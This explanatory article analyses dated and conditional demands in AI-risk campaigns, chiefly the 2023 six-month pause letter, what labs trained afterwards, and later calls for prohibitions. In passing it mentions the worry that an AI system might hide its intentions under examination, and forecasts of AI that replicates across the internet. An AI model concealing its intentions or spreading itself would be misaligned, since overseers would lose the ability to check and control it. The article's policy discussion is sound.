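# Dated demands in AI advocacy campaigns and what followed when the dates passed

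## What is a dated demand, and how does it differ from a forecast?

A dated demand is a request that a named party do something for a set time or by a set date. Campaigners concerned about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have made several since 2023. The best known appeared in an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to observe a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. No such pause followed. In September 2025, the signatories of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to reach an international agreement on prohibitions for AI by the end of 2026. As of 6 December 2026, that deadline had not yet passed.

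Some campaigners work for nonprofits such as the Future of Life Institute or the French Center for AI Safety, which runs the red-lines campaign with another nonprofit, The Future Society. Others belong to PauseAI, a protest movement that the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023. Well-known scientists also support the campaigns, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, who signed both the 2023 letter and the red-lines call. People inside the companies occasionally do too. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Campaigners address companies when they want something stopped at once, and governments when they want a rule that binds every company. They also address the public, mostly in the hope that voters will press companies and governments to act.

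A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at almost any intellectual task, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all such tasks. Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated capability. In this debate, a pause is a temporary stop to training only the AI systems above a stated level of power. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that an agreement would prohibit in all circumstances, such as letting an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

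### Four kinds of statement

A duration demand is for something to last a set time, such as the six-month pause that the signatories of the 2023 letter wanted. Its end date depends on when it starts. The signatories wanted the laboratories to stop immediately, so the six months, counted from publication, would have ended in late September 2023. The passing of that date showed little more than that the laboratories had not started the pause when the signatories wanted, since the six months never began. A laboratory that stopped in October 2023 and resumed in April 2024 would have done what the signatories wanted, only late.

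In a target-date demand, the speaker wants something finished by a set date, such as an international agreement by the end of 2026. Because the date is fixed, nobody has to work out when a countdown began. If the date passes without an agreement, the demand is unmet, even if governments agree a year later. How much the delay matters depends on why the campaigners chose that date, which may not be clear from the wording of the demand.

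A conditional demand applies until a stated condition is met. PauseAI's members, for example, want a halt to the training of the most powerful general systems at least until developers know how to build them safely. This demand has no deadline, so journalists cannot report that one has passed. However, somebody must judge whether the condition has been met, and a laboratory that dislikes the test can dispute it indefinitely.

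A dated forecast predicts that something will happen by a set date, and it can turn out false. Someone who states flatly that AI will do all programming by the end of 2027 is wrong if people are still programming on 1 January 2028. Someone who gives 2027 as a median puts about half the probability on later years or on never, so if AI isn't doing all programming by the end of 2027, that is only mild evidence against the forecast.

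A demand, such as "shut the door", cannot turn out false because it does not describe anything. But a date usually rests on at least two beliefs, either of which may be mistaken. One is that the addressee could act in time, and the other is that acting later would be worse. If no group of governments could have negotiated a treaty in fifteen months, then campaigners who wanted one by then misjudged diplomacy (or wanted less than they asked for), regardless of how AI develops.

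The following examples are invented. "By 2028 no company will be able to control its best model" is a dated forecast, even if the speaker hopes it will prompt someone to act. "Train no larger models until outside auditors can certify them" is a conditional demand. "Agree by 2026, because we may lose control by 2027" combines a target-date demand with a dated forecast, and each needs its own test.

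If 2026 ends with no agreement, the demand has not been met, but the forecast has not yet been tested. If 2027 then ends with people still in control, that is weak evidence against the forecast, since the speaker said only "may". It also removes the reason for that particular date, but not any other reason for an agreement. If governments instead agree in 2026 and nobody loses control in 2027, it is hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong or the agreement worked, because the forecast was presumably about what would happen without an agreement. This kind of forecast can therefore be tested clearly only if the demand attached to it is not met.

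### Why campaigners set dates

A minister can support an undated request for an international agreement for years without acting on it or doing anything that counts as refusing it. Campaigners set a date so that inaction after it passes looks like a refusal.

A date also lets supporters work backwards to intermediate steps. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* named a summit in India in February 2026 and a United Nations meeting in Geneva that July as occasions for partial progress, so that an observer could tell well before December whether the plan was on course. Dates also attract press coverage. Several news outlets returned to the 2023 letter that September, when its six months were up. This publicity comes whether or not anyone has met the demand, which helps a campaign with few other ways of staying in the news, but the coverage may well report that nothing happened.

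These reasons would hold however fast or slowly AI was advancing. Campaigners may also choose a date because they expect a dangerous capability in a certain year and want a rule in place before it arrives. The red-lines organisers argue partly in this way, citing a forecast with a median date of 2027 for AI systems that can replicate and spread across the internet on their own. If the forecast is wrong, a date based on it may be wrong too. News that AI progress has slowed would be a reason to move such a date, but not one chosen because a diplomatic meeting ends in December.

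### What deadlines do to bargainers

There is evidence that a deadline can force a decision. In 1988 Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker published bargaining experiments in which agreements bunched just before time ran out. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) describes this bunching as far more robust to changes in the game than other features of the outcome. It also mentions a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70 per cent settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13 per cent on the day of the trial.

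The 1988 work grew out of experiments that Roth and various collaborators had begun in the late 1970s. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, describes how two players at separate terminals had 100 lottery tickets to divide between them. Each ticket gave its holder a one per cent chance of a cash prize, typically $5 for one player and $20 for the other. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, explains that the experiments used tickets to stop differences in the players' taste for risk from affecting the result. The players could send messages and proposals as often as they liked while a clock on the screen counted off the time. A pair with no agreement at the end got nothing. In three of the earlier experiments, disagreement rates ran from 8 to 33 per cent, although almost any split would have left both players better off.

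Crawford points out that if delay carries no penalty until the deadline, all that matters about a player's strategy is the lowest share the player will accept by then. Conceding early gives something away for no benefit, which would explain why players wait so long. *Reaching Consensus Under a Deadline* (2019) surveys experiments that fit this account: players concede faster as the deadline approaches, most agreements come in the final seconds, and even complete information hardly speeds them up. Bargainers also tend to believe that revealing their own deadline will hurt them, contrary to what theory predicts. In some settings, according to the same survey, a third or more of negotiations may end without agreement.

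A deadline can change the terms of a deal as well as its timing. Gneezy and colleagues had pairs of players divide 25 tokens worth five cents each. A proposer made offers that could only go up, and a responder could accept or wait for more. Without a deadline, a responder facing a purely selfish proposer should in theory be able to hold out until the proposer has a single token left. With a deadline, the proposer can wait until the last second and make one take-it-or-leave-it offer, which in theory leaves the responder with a single token. The actual results were far less extreme but moved in the predicted direction. The average accepted offer was 13.34 tokens with no deadline, 11.48 with a three-minute deadline and 10.52 with a one-minute deadline.

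Agreements were also rarer with a deadline. Players reached one in 262 of 300 games (87 per cent) without a deadline, 359 of 450 (80 per cent) with a three-minute deadline, and 351 of 450 (78 per cent) with a one-minute deadline.

This evidence applies only partly to campaigns. In the games with a deadline, both players knew it as a rule of the game, the experimenter enforced it, and missing it left both with nothing. A company or government that receives a dated demand has usually accepted no such rule. Most importantly, if the date passes without an agreement, things go on as before, and a company that wants to train larger models may prefer that to anything the campaigners could offer. There is no particular reason to expect a rush of concessions from such a company just before the date. In the lawsuits, by contrast, a court sets the trial date, and a trial is expensive for both sides.

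A campaign's date can gain some force if a legislature writes it into law, or if it coincides with a summit where ministers would be embarrassed to arrive with nothing. Embarrassment is a penalty only if voters or allies are paying attention, so dates probably work best for campaigners who already have some influence. These experiments are only indirect evidence about advocacy, because none of them included an outsider who set a deadline for other people's negotiations.

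### Three senses of credibility

Whether advocates lose credibility over a missed date depends on what "credibility" means. It can mean accuracy (their claims prove true), candour (they mean what they say) or influence (they can get results). A group may have one of these without the others. For example, a group whose forecasts fail may still gain influence if events frighten people anyway, and one with an excellent forecasting record may have no influence.

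Comparing advocates' forecasts with events would show whether the forecasts had become less accurate. Showing that an audience believes they are less accurate requires evidence from the audience, such as a legislator who cites a failed prediction when dismissing a new one, or a survey in which trust falls after the prediction fails. An unmet demand, such as a call for a pause that no laboratory began, is not a failed forecast, because a demand asks for an action rather than predicting an event. For the same reason, research on false alarms, in which people hear a warning and no disaster follows, bears more directly on forecasts than on demands.

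An advocate can be wrong about everything and still be candid. Showing a lack of candour would require evidence of conduct that conflicts with the demand, such as a signatory calling for a pause while hiring staff to train a larger model, or organisers privately describing their date as a stunt. A campaigner who threatens to respond to a missed date and then does nothing also gives people a reason to doubt the next threat.

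Setting a date that one privately thinks impossible is a harder case. Negotiators routinely open high, and few people call them liars for it. But a campaigner who tells the public that the world must act by December, without believing that December matters, has made a claim about the world as well as an opening bid. Suspicion of this kind can make agreement less likely. In one of the lottery-ticket experiments that Roth describes, disagreement was most common, at 33 per cent, when the player with the $5 prize could not tell whether the other player's doubts about that prize were honest or a bargaining ploy.

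Showing that campaigners lost influence after a demand went unmet requires comparing their influence before and after the date. Signs of a loss would include fewer meetings with ministers, fewer signatures on the next letter, and officials no longer using the campaigners' wording. An unmet demand looks worst when judged by influence, because the campaigners asked and the addressee did nothing, but this only shows how much influence they had at the time. Campaigners who had little influence when they set the date had little to lose. Even a clear fall could have another cause, such as a change of government in the same months.

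## What did the March 2023 letter ask for, and what happened in the six months that followed?

The Future of Life Institute's letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, but most people first heard of it a week later. Perrigo (2023) reported on it for *Time* on 29 March, in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*. By then it had more than 1,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and at least four Google employees. Someone had posted the letter on social media before the institute's embargo lifted, and pranksters added false signatures. The name of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared on the list and then disappeared. The institute counted 27,565 signatures by early May and more than 30,000 by September. It measured the six months from 22 March, so they ended on 22 September.

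### The wording of the letter

The central request in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is for a pause of "at least 6 months". The signatories did not say what would end the pause after that minimum, but an earlier passage suggests a condition, saying that developers should build powerful AI systems only once there is good reason for confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. The institute's staff soon dropped the "at least". On 31 March, in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), they restated the request as a pause "for 6 months". In September they marked the letter's expiry, which makes sense only for a fixed term.

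The letter also did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". Staff responded to this complaint in the FAQs, saying that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but they did not name one. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's training computation secret, so a rival laboratory that wanted to comply would have had to guess the threshold.

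The letter asked for a pause only in training. Companies could still sell GPT-4, connect it to other software, or release a new model weaker than GPT-4, and the signatories stated explicitly that they did not want AI development in general to stop. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, but they proposed no method of verification. If the companies could not arrange such a pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter did not define "quickly", say how long the moratorium should last, or specify which governments should act.

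The signatories also wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. Any system following the protocols was to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Researchers were to concentrate on making existing systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy. At the same time, developers were to help policymakers create new regulatory authorities, track large pools of computing power, develop watermarks for AI output, set up auditing and certification, and establish liability for harm that AI causes. The signatories also wanted public money for safety research, and institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption they expected.

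To support their demand, the signatories quoted a recent OpenAI statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of the computation used for the most advanced ones. They replied that this point had come, in effect setting a date for a commitment that OpenAI had left undated.

### Why six months

Neither the letter nor the FAQs contain an estimate of how long the protocols would take to write. When asked whether a pause would let other countries catch up, staff replied that six months was too short for that. This was the reason they gave for the length, and it explains why the pause should not be much longer, but it doesn't show that six months would be long enough to achieve anything. The letter also asked for "at least" six months, and every extension would make the reassurance about other countries less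 convincing.

Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google that spring to warn about the technology, thought a pause made no sense because the research would then happen in China (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, called the letter's request "not plausibly implementable".

The Future of Life Institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent. Biologists had halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because they feared the hazards. At the conference, leading scientists and government experts ruled out certain experiments and wrote rules under which others could go ahead. The institute says this led to huge progress in biotechnology. Asilomar shows that researchers can stop voluntarily and start again under rules they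 have agreed on, but it is a weaker guide to how companies behave when they are competing to sell products based on the research.

The institute's staff knew about this difficulty. They believed the laboratories would like a pause but felt pressure to keep up with one another, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. This is presumably why the letter called for a pause that included "all key actors". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, described the problem in much the same way on a podcast in March 2023, calling it "sort of a collective action problem". A company in that position might welcome a joint pause but refuse to go first, and the letter included no procedure for getting everyone to stop at once.

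Staff also conceded that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", so the pause was not meant to last until the letter's whole programme was complete. Staff hoped the companies would use the time to coordinate on safety, and that the proposal would help build political will for the rest. The institute published its own policy recommendations only on 12 April, three weeks into the six months.

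Ben Pace, an organiser in the AI safety community, thought a six-month pause would be good and would have signed a shorter letter that asked for little else. Pace did not sign this one because its sentence about protocols implied that experts could find ones that were safe beyond a reasonable doubt within six months. Pace did not believe that any such protocols existed. Even if the campaign succeeded and the companies paused, they might come back with protocols that they declared safe by that standard. If Pace then objected, they could fairly ask why Pace had signed the letter, and they would have reason not to take Pace's public statements at face value again.

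Another reader replied that the signatories had asked for a pause of *at least* six months, so someone who saw no adequate protocols in sight could sign in good conscience, taking the letter as support for an indefinite pause. Pace accepted the point but still declined to sign, mainly because of the clause about a government moratorium. To Pace, the clause looked like an empty threat, since the institute could not make any government act. Pace also feared that officials would use vague new powers badly.

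The reply about "at least" is correct as a reading of the text, but it creates a different problem, one of candour. A company that agreed to six months because of the headline would have found at the end that some signatories had meant an indefinite stop all along. Another participant in the discussion raised a possible way round this. Testers might be able to certify that a system was too weak to do serious damage, even though nobody could yet certify that a powerful one was well-behaved. Protocols of that sort might have been feasible in six months, but they would have fallen well short of what the letter describes.

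### What the companies trained and released

Altman responded on 13 April, speaking by video to an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He said that an earlier version of the letter had wrongly claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5, and that the company would not do so for some time. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) reports that he told a US Senate hearing on 16 May that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 within the next six months, and said in early June that the company was "nowhere close" to starting.

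If Altman's account was true, OpenAI did not train a successor to GPT-4 during the six months, and it had its own reasons for waiting. The stop the signatories had asked for would then have required little change from the market leader. It still wasn't the pause they wanted, because Altman was describing a plan that he could have changed and that no outsider could check. Morgan Stanley analysts had claimed in February, based on Nvidia's chip sales, that GPT-5's training had already begun.

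Later evidence fits Altman's account better. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, its next large model, in November 2023, and did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks how much computation goes into AI models, estimates that training GPT-4 Turbo took 2.2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, or basic arithmetic steps), close to the 2.1 × 10²⁵ it estimates for GPT-4. Both estimates are rough, so a moderate increase is possible.

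Altman also said the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, according to Digital Trends. He told the same audience that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter left out. He probably meant plugins, which let the model search the web and run code. His criticism is fair, because a rule about training does not slow a company that makes an existing model more useful, and possibly more dangerous, by giving it tools.

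Google, by contrast, announced its newest language model, PaLM 2, in May and added that the next one, Gemini, was "still in training" (Google, 2023). An outside consultant guessed that the training ran from roughly May to November 2023 (*Google DeepMind Gemini*). Google released the middle-sized version, Gemini Pro, on 6 December 2023 and the largest, Gemini Ultra, on 8 February 2024.

By the measure the institute's staff had proposed, Gemini Ultra probably exceeded the letter's limit. Epoch AI estimates its training computation at 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 2.4 times GPT-4's. That margin is uncertain because Epoch AI based the Gemini figure partly on the model's benchmark scores, and when its researchers tried that method on models whose computation they knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. But other published estimates for Gemini Ultra are higher, up to 9 × 10²⁵. On 28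 August, during the six months, the semiconductor analysts Patel and Nishball (2023) wrote in *Google Gemini Eats The World* that they expected Google to exceed GPT-4's training computation five times over by the end of the year. They also wrote that Google had already begun training Gemini's successor.

The other well-known models of the period were smaller. Meta released Llama 2 in July, and Anthropic released Claude 2. Hurst's Euronews article, *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments*, cited both as signs that the major companies had not paused. Neither is on Epoch AI's list of models trained with an estimated 10²⁵ FLOP or more, a threshold about half of GPT-4's figure. An earlier Epoch AI survey found that GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were the largest models in its database. Meta and Anthropic could therefore probably have trained Llama 2 and Claude 2 without breaking the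 pause the letter asked for.

In July Musk announced a new AI company, xAI (Fortune, 2023). Strictly, he did nothing in those months that the letter ruled out, because founding a company is not the same as training a system more powerful than GPT-4, and xAI released its first model on Epoch AI's list, Grok-2, in August 2024. But his call to step back from a "dangerous race" is hard to reconcile with entering that race less than four months later. Of all the events of the period, this one gives the best grounds for doubting a signatory's candour, though it counts only against Musk and not against the other 30,000 signatories.

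Journalists correctly concluded that the letter had failed, but often for the wrong reasons. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) cites as evidence that almost every technology business was adding chatbots or image generators to its products, which the signatories had not asked anyone to stop doing. The one activity that clearly conflicted with their request was the training of Gemini. It was largely invisible to the public, and the largest Gemini model came out more than four months after the six months had ended. Judging by releases alone would have meant overlooking Google and blaming Meta and Anthropic, which had probably complied by accident.

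No pause took place on the letter's own terms. No laboratory announced one, nobody verified one, and at least one key actor kept training. What happened varied more than the headlines suggested, because only a company with both the chips and the desire to overtake GPT-4 had anything to give up. Google had both, and stopping at GPT-4's level would have left OpenAI in the lead for at least another six months. Neither the letter nor the FAQs contains anything that would have compensated Google for that.

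### What governments did, and how much of it was the letter's doing

No government imposed a moratorium, and none passed an AI law in response to the letter within the six months. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic who had signed the letter, complained in September that there had been plenty of talk and photo opportunities but no new laws.

Governments and lawmakers did a good deal short of passing legislation. The US Senate held hearings. The White House called in technology executives and obtained voluntary safety commitments from their companies. In June the European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act, the European Union's planned law on AI, by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The British government announced a summit on AI safety for November. In a speech on 13 September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, referred to a possible risk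 of extinction from AI. The same day, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, brought more than a dozen technology executives to the first meeting of a forum to inform lawmakers.

A few of these events had a visible link to the letter. Hurst reports that it was cited at a Senate hearing and that the European Parliament formally replied to it. According to the Future of Life Institute, within days of the launch the UN's cultural agency, UNESCO, was using the letter to press its member states for faster progress on its existing AI ethics principles. This is decent evidence that officials had read the letter and found it useful. It doesn't show that the letter changed what they did, and UNESCO plainly had its own programme to promote.

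Timing is the only evidence linking the letter to most of the other steps, and several of them have better explanations. Mark Brakel, the institute's policy director, recalled that the European Commission first proposed the AI Act when GPT-3 was the model under discussion. His colleagues had lobbied from the start for the law to cover general-purpose systems like GPT, and they may well have helped strengthen the draft, but that work was separate from the letter and began before it. Italy's privacy regulator gave OpenAI until the end of April to comply with data-protection law, a step unrelated to giant training runs. Von der Leyen was quoting a different text, a one-sentence statement on extinction that the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, had published in May.

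A larger difficulty is that nobody can separate the letter's effects from those of the chatbots themselves. The letter came out two weeks after GPT-4 and four months after ChatGPT, and politicians whose constituents, children and staff had all started using a chatbot would have held hearings anyway. The institute's staff acknowledged at the time that the momentum went far beyond their own efforts.

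The most plausible claim for the letter is narrower. Before it, a politician who asked whether companies should slow down risked looking foolish, and afterwards that politician could point to a list of eminent scientists. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, published the day the six months ended, says the organisers helped make it normal to voice deep fears about AI but lost the battle over the pause itself. That seems about right, though it would be hard to measure. A letter with the same signatories and no set duration might have had as much influence, unless the bluntness of "pause for six months" was what got it onto front pages. Brakel told Hurst that the institute had not expected so strong a response.

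### The institute's reviews at six and twelve months

The day before the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). The statement opens with what had changed since the letter: a stronger draft law in Europe, congressional hearings, emergency meetings at the White House, and polls in which the public favoured slowing down. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said the companies acknowledged the risks and the possible need for a pause but were "unable or unwilling" to say when or how a slowdown might occur.

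The institute's staff asked lawmakers to require registration of large concentrations of computing power, rigorous audits, and licences that a developer could obtain only by proving a system safe. They set no date for any of these measures. Most were already on the letter's list of parallel work, so the staff were not abandoning their programme, but they did not ask for another six months, the only request in the letter with a duration. The letter had called on companies to act first, with governments stepping in if they did not, but by September the institute was looking mainly to governments.

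Eight prominent signatories added comments, and they disagreed about how things had gone. Yoshua Bengio saw "great openness to dialogue" among governments. Danielle Allen, a political scientist at Harvard, was relieved at how much effort public officials were making. Marcus was as worried as before, "if not more so". The Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* was franker, saying that a pause "never materialized" and that the race between companies had, if anything, intensified.

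By then Aguirre told Axios that he was "pretty hopeful" about the British summit as the best remaining chance of slowing AI down, and that it was critical for China to play a leading part. The reporter called this a subtle reframing of the original goal. The change was substantial in that the letter had asked companies to stop work at once, while a summit of governments could at most begin a process. But the letter had also called for governments to step in if the companies did not stop. Aguirre dismissed the White House's voluntary commitments as "not nearly up to the task". In the same article, the investor Reid Hoffman accused the organisers of damaging their credibility with AI developers.

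On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had not paused and "if anything they have sped up", spending vast sums on infrastructure for still larger models. He welcomed three developments from the six months after the expiry: President Biden's executive order directing developers to share safety test results with the government, a declaration signed by 28 countries at the British summit, and the European Parliament's approval of the AI Act. But he thought the technology had advanced faster than the rules.

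Aguirre called the letter's measures more urgent than ever and listed safety protocols with independent audits, regulators with real powers, legal liability, and public money for research, but not the pause itself. He had also given up on the companies, which he thought were mainly committed to speed and their own competitive advantage. Safety would have to be "imposed from the outside". That is a reasonable lesson from a voluntary request that nobody accepted, although critics such as Gomez had predicted as much in the first months.

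### Was it always meant to start a debate?

On 22 September 2023 Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told the news site Semafor that he "was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause" (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*). He said his key goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and that by that standard the letter was an overwhelming success. Someone whose campaign had failed would also say this, so it matters whether anyone had said it earlier.

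Pichai guessed in March 2023 that the people behind the letter probably intended it as "a conversation starter". On the day of the launch coverage, Marcus told Perrigo that he had signed because he felt a responsibility to speak out, and he could have felt that without expecting anything to come of the letter. Simeon Campos, who ran an AI safety startup, gave a more literal reason in Perrigo's article. He said developers must slow down so that society could adapt.

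In June, with three months left, Musk told a conference in Paris that he hadn't thought anyone would agree to the pause, but had wanted to say "for the record" that there should be one. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study based on interviews with signatories, was published the same month. It reports that many interviewees truly identified with the call for a pause, but none had strong confidence that it was realistic, and very few had signed because they thought the letter might bring one about. One interviewee doubted that anybody who signed had expected a six-month pause. The interviewees may not be typical of the tens of thousands who signed, and by June they had already seen the companies carry on. But they spoke well before the six months ended, so they had no failed deadline to explain away.

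The institute had put it differently at the start. In the FAQs of 31 March, its staff wrote that "the central hope" was for the racing companies to pause and coordinate on safety. They mentioned as a further benefit that the letter could help to channel political will. They did not say in the FAQs or the letter that they thought an immediate pause unlikely.

Tegmark could sincerely have wanted a pause in March while thinking it improbable. The two accounts of the letter's purpose are harder to reconcile, because the FAQs in March described a pause as the central hope, while Tegmark said in September that the key goal had been a conversation. Perhaps he and the staff who wrote the FAQs had different aims from the beginning. This would not be surprising, since institute staff drafted the letter in consultation with outside experts and the heads of several nonprofits, and most signatories saw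 it only when they were asked to sign. Or Tegmark may have remembered the goal differently once he knew the result.

Signatories were giving versions of the debate-starting explanation by June at the latest, so it was not invented in September. But anyone relying on what the institute published in March would have believed that the letter's main aim was to get the laboratories to stop. Judged by that aim, the letter failed. Tegmark's later standard is a much weaker test, because almost any letter that gets into the newspapers would meet it.

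## What did campaigners ask for after the six months, and did any pause come?

In the best-known calls since September 2023 for a stop to AI training, campaigners have asked for a stop that lasts until developers meet a condition, usually showing that a system is safe, rather than for a fixed period. In 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its training twice, first for two weeks and later for about eleven days. It made both decisions alone, and the evidence suggests that the cause was its own security failures rather than pressure from campaigners.

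### From six months to "until"

PauseAI (2024) wants developers to stop training any systems more powerful than GPT-4. The demand has no expiry date. The halt would last "until we know how to build them safely" and until they can be put under democratic control. A system would count as more powerful if it had over 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), if its training took over 10²⁵ FLOP, or if it seemed likely to outperform GPT-4. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 itself exceeds the computation limit. Google and xAI had both passed that limit by October 2024, when PauseAI issued this version of the demand.

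PauseAI's members want individual countries, above all the United States, to start pausing "right now", but they accept that no country or company will hold back for long while others carry on. So they also want a treaty that every member of the United Nations signs, and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to approve large training runs. Runs above the GPT-4 threshold could go ahead only if developers could guarantee the system's safety. If that proves impossible, PauseAI says governments should never allow such runs.

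This was not simply a reaction to a missed date, since PauseAI began in May 2023, while the six months were still running, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs. The change was larger for the Future of Life Institute, which launched a new open letter on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the project has "strong public buy-in". The statement has 71,390 signatures, more than twice as many as the 2023 letter had that September, though 5,000 of them come from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

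The prohibition proposed in 2025 could last far longer than the pause proposed in 2023, but it would block less at first. The 2023 pause would have blocked the next model larger than GPT-4. Under the 2025 prohibition, a company could train many larger models and claim that none was superintelligence, and the statement sets no threshold for settling the dispute.

Signatories also disagree about what they signed. One of them, writing in Asia Times, calls the statement a demand for a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause of 2023. In the institute's press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the statement "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence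 For Now*, takes it to mean waiting until the risk of everyone dying, or of people losing control of the future, is very low but not necessarily zero. The text fits all three readings. Read strictly, it sets two minimum requirements, and a government that thought both had been met could still keep the prohibition.

### Dates against conditions

The six-month length was not tied to any result in safety research. The Future of Life Institute hoped the companies would coordinate during the pause, but the pause would have ended after six months even if they had coordinated badly. A pause that lasts until a condition is met is tied to the reason for pausing. It also spares campaigners from having to mark a date that passed without a pause, as the institute did in September 2023.

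The main objection is that a condition nobody can meet amounts to a permanent ban. A critic of long pauses made this argument in 2023 to effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. If governments paused training until companies proved their systems safe, companies would have to address the central worry about advanced AI, which is that a system might hide its intentions even under close examination. No existing method can rule that out. The critic did not expect anyone to meet the standard in six months, and doubted that anyone would in decades. Meanwhile chips would keep improving, so companies could make a sudden leap in capability once the pause ended. A longer pause would allow a bigger leap, which would give officials more reason to extend the pause again.

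This objection applies as much to dated pauses as to conditional ones. If the critic is right, a six-month moratorium becomes conditional once the six months end and someone asks whether it is safe to resume. The critic's best example is Germany, where a three-month nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident in 2011 became part of a complete exit from nuclear power. The example of nuclear testing is weaker, because the moratorium that began in 1958 collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, two years before a treaty banned tests above ground. The critic concedes that biologists soon lifted their moratorium on recombinant DNA, which they could do because they had agreed on safety rules. Whether an AI pause would end therefore depends a good deal on whether researchers can find comparable rules.

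A supporter of the 2023 letter, writing in a related debate, accepted much of the prediction but did not treat it as an objection. The supporter argued that nobody should presume a pause will be temporary, because the next generation of systems may prove impossible to make safe, in which case nobody should build them. The critic answers that a ban lasting decades would need worldwide surveillance, because training keeps getting cheaper. PauseAI partly agrees about training costs. Its members expect that people will eventually be able to train potentially superintelligent models for a few thousand dollars, and they suggest considering limits on better chips and on publishing training methods.

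The two sides differ mainly over how likely a catastrophe is, and their positions have little to do with whether the original demand had a date. The critic would accept even a global police state if disaster were clearly imminent, but in 2023 found little evidence that it was. Someone who thinks extinction is likely will see an indefinite extension as the pause working as intended.

The standard matters more, because a guarantee of safety may be unattainable for any complex technology, while regulators could in principle set and test for a risk that is "very low, not zero". In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, PauseAI also proposes a way to approve certain training runs during a pause, so that researchers could keep learning how to make AI safe. That would give them some chance of meeting the condition, although PauseAI still opposes any restart before they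 do.

Conditional demands also share a weakness with other undated requests, because they set no deadline that anyone can miss. The *Statement on Superintelligence* also doesn't name anyone to decide when scientists have reached a consensus. Polls could roughly measure public support. According to Hardin, 64 per cent of Americans in a poll that the institute released with the statement thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Scientific consensus has no obvious equivalent measure, and the companies employ many of the scientists.

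### What the companies offered and did in 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a statement by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on the growing use of AI to develop AI. They write that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. They expect Anthropic would use the option if other developers at or near the frontier also stopped and each could verify that the others had. They think this would require several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to take part. They argue that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change which laboratory leads.

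Favaro and Clark add that a credible pause needs a stated trigger, a stated condition for lifting it and an adjudicator. PauseAI's proposal includes a condition and an adjudicator, while the *Statement on Superintelligence* has conditions but no adjudicator. Anthropic's own offer so far has none of the three, although the company promised research on the systems that a pause would require.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group that has long opposed a global pause, replied that the hard part is getting rival states to commit, not working out what to do, and that no government could enforce a pause against another of sufficient size and power. This is a serious objection to a pause that depends on every major developer. It is a weaker objection to research into verification, which the group concedes might help, because governments that distrust one another are unlikely to commit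 to a pause they cannot check.

In July, employees of the frontier companies made a similar request to government. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 1,324 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their core request did not yet include a slowdown.

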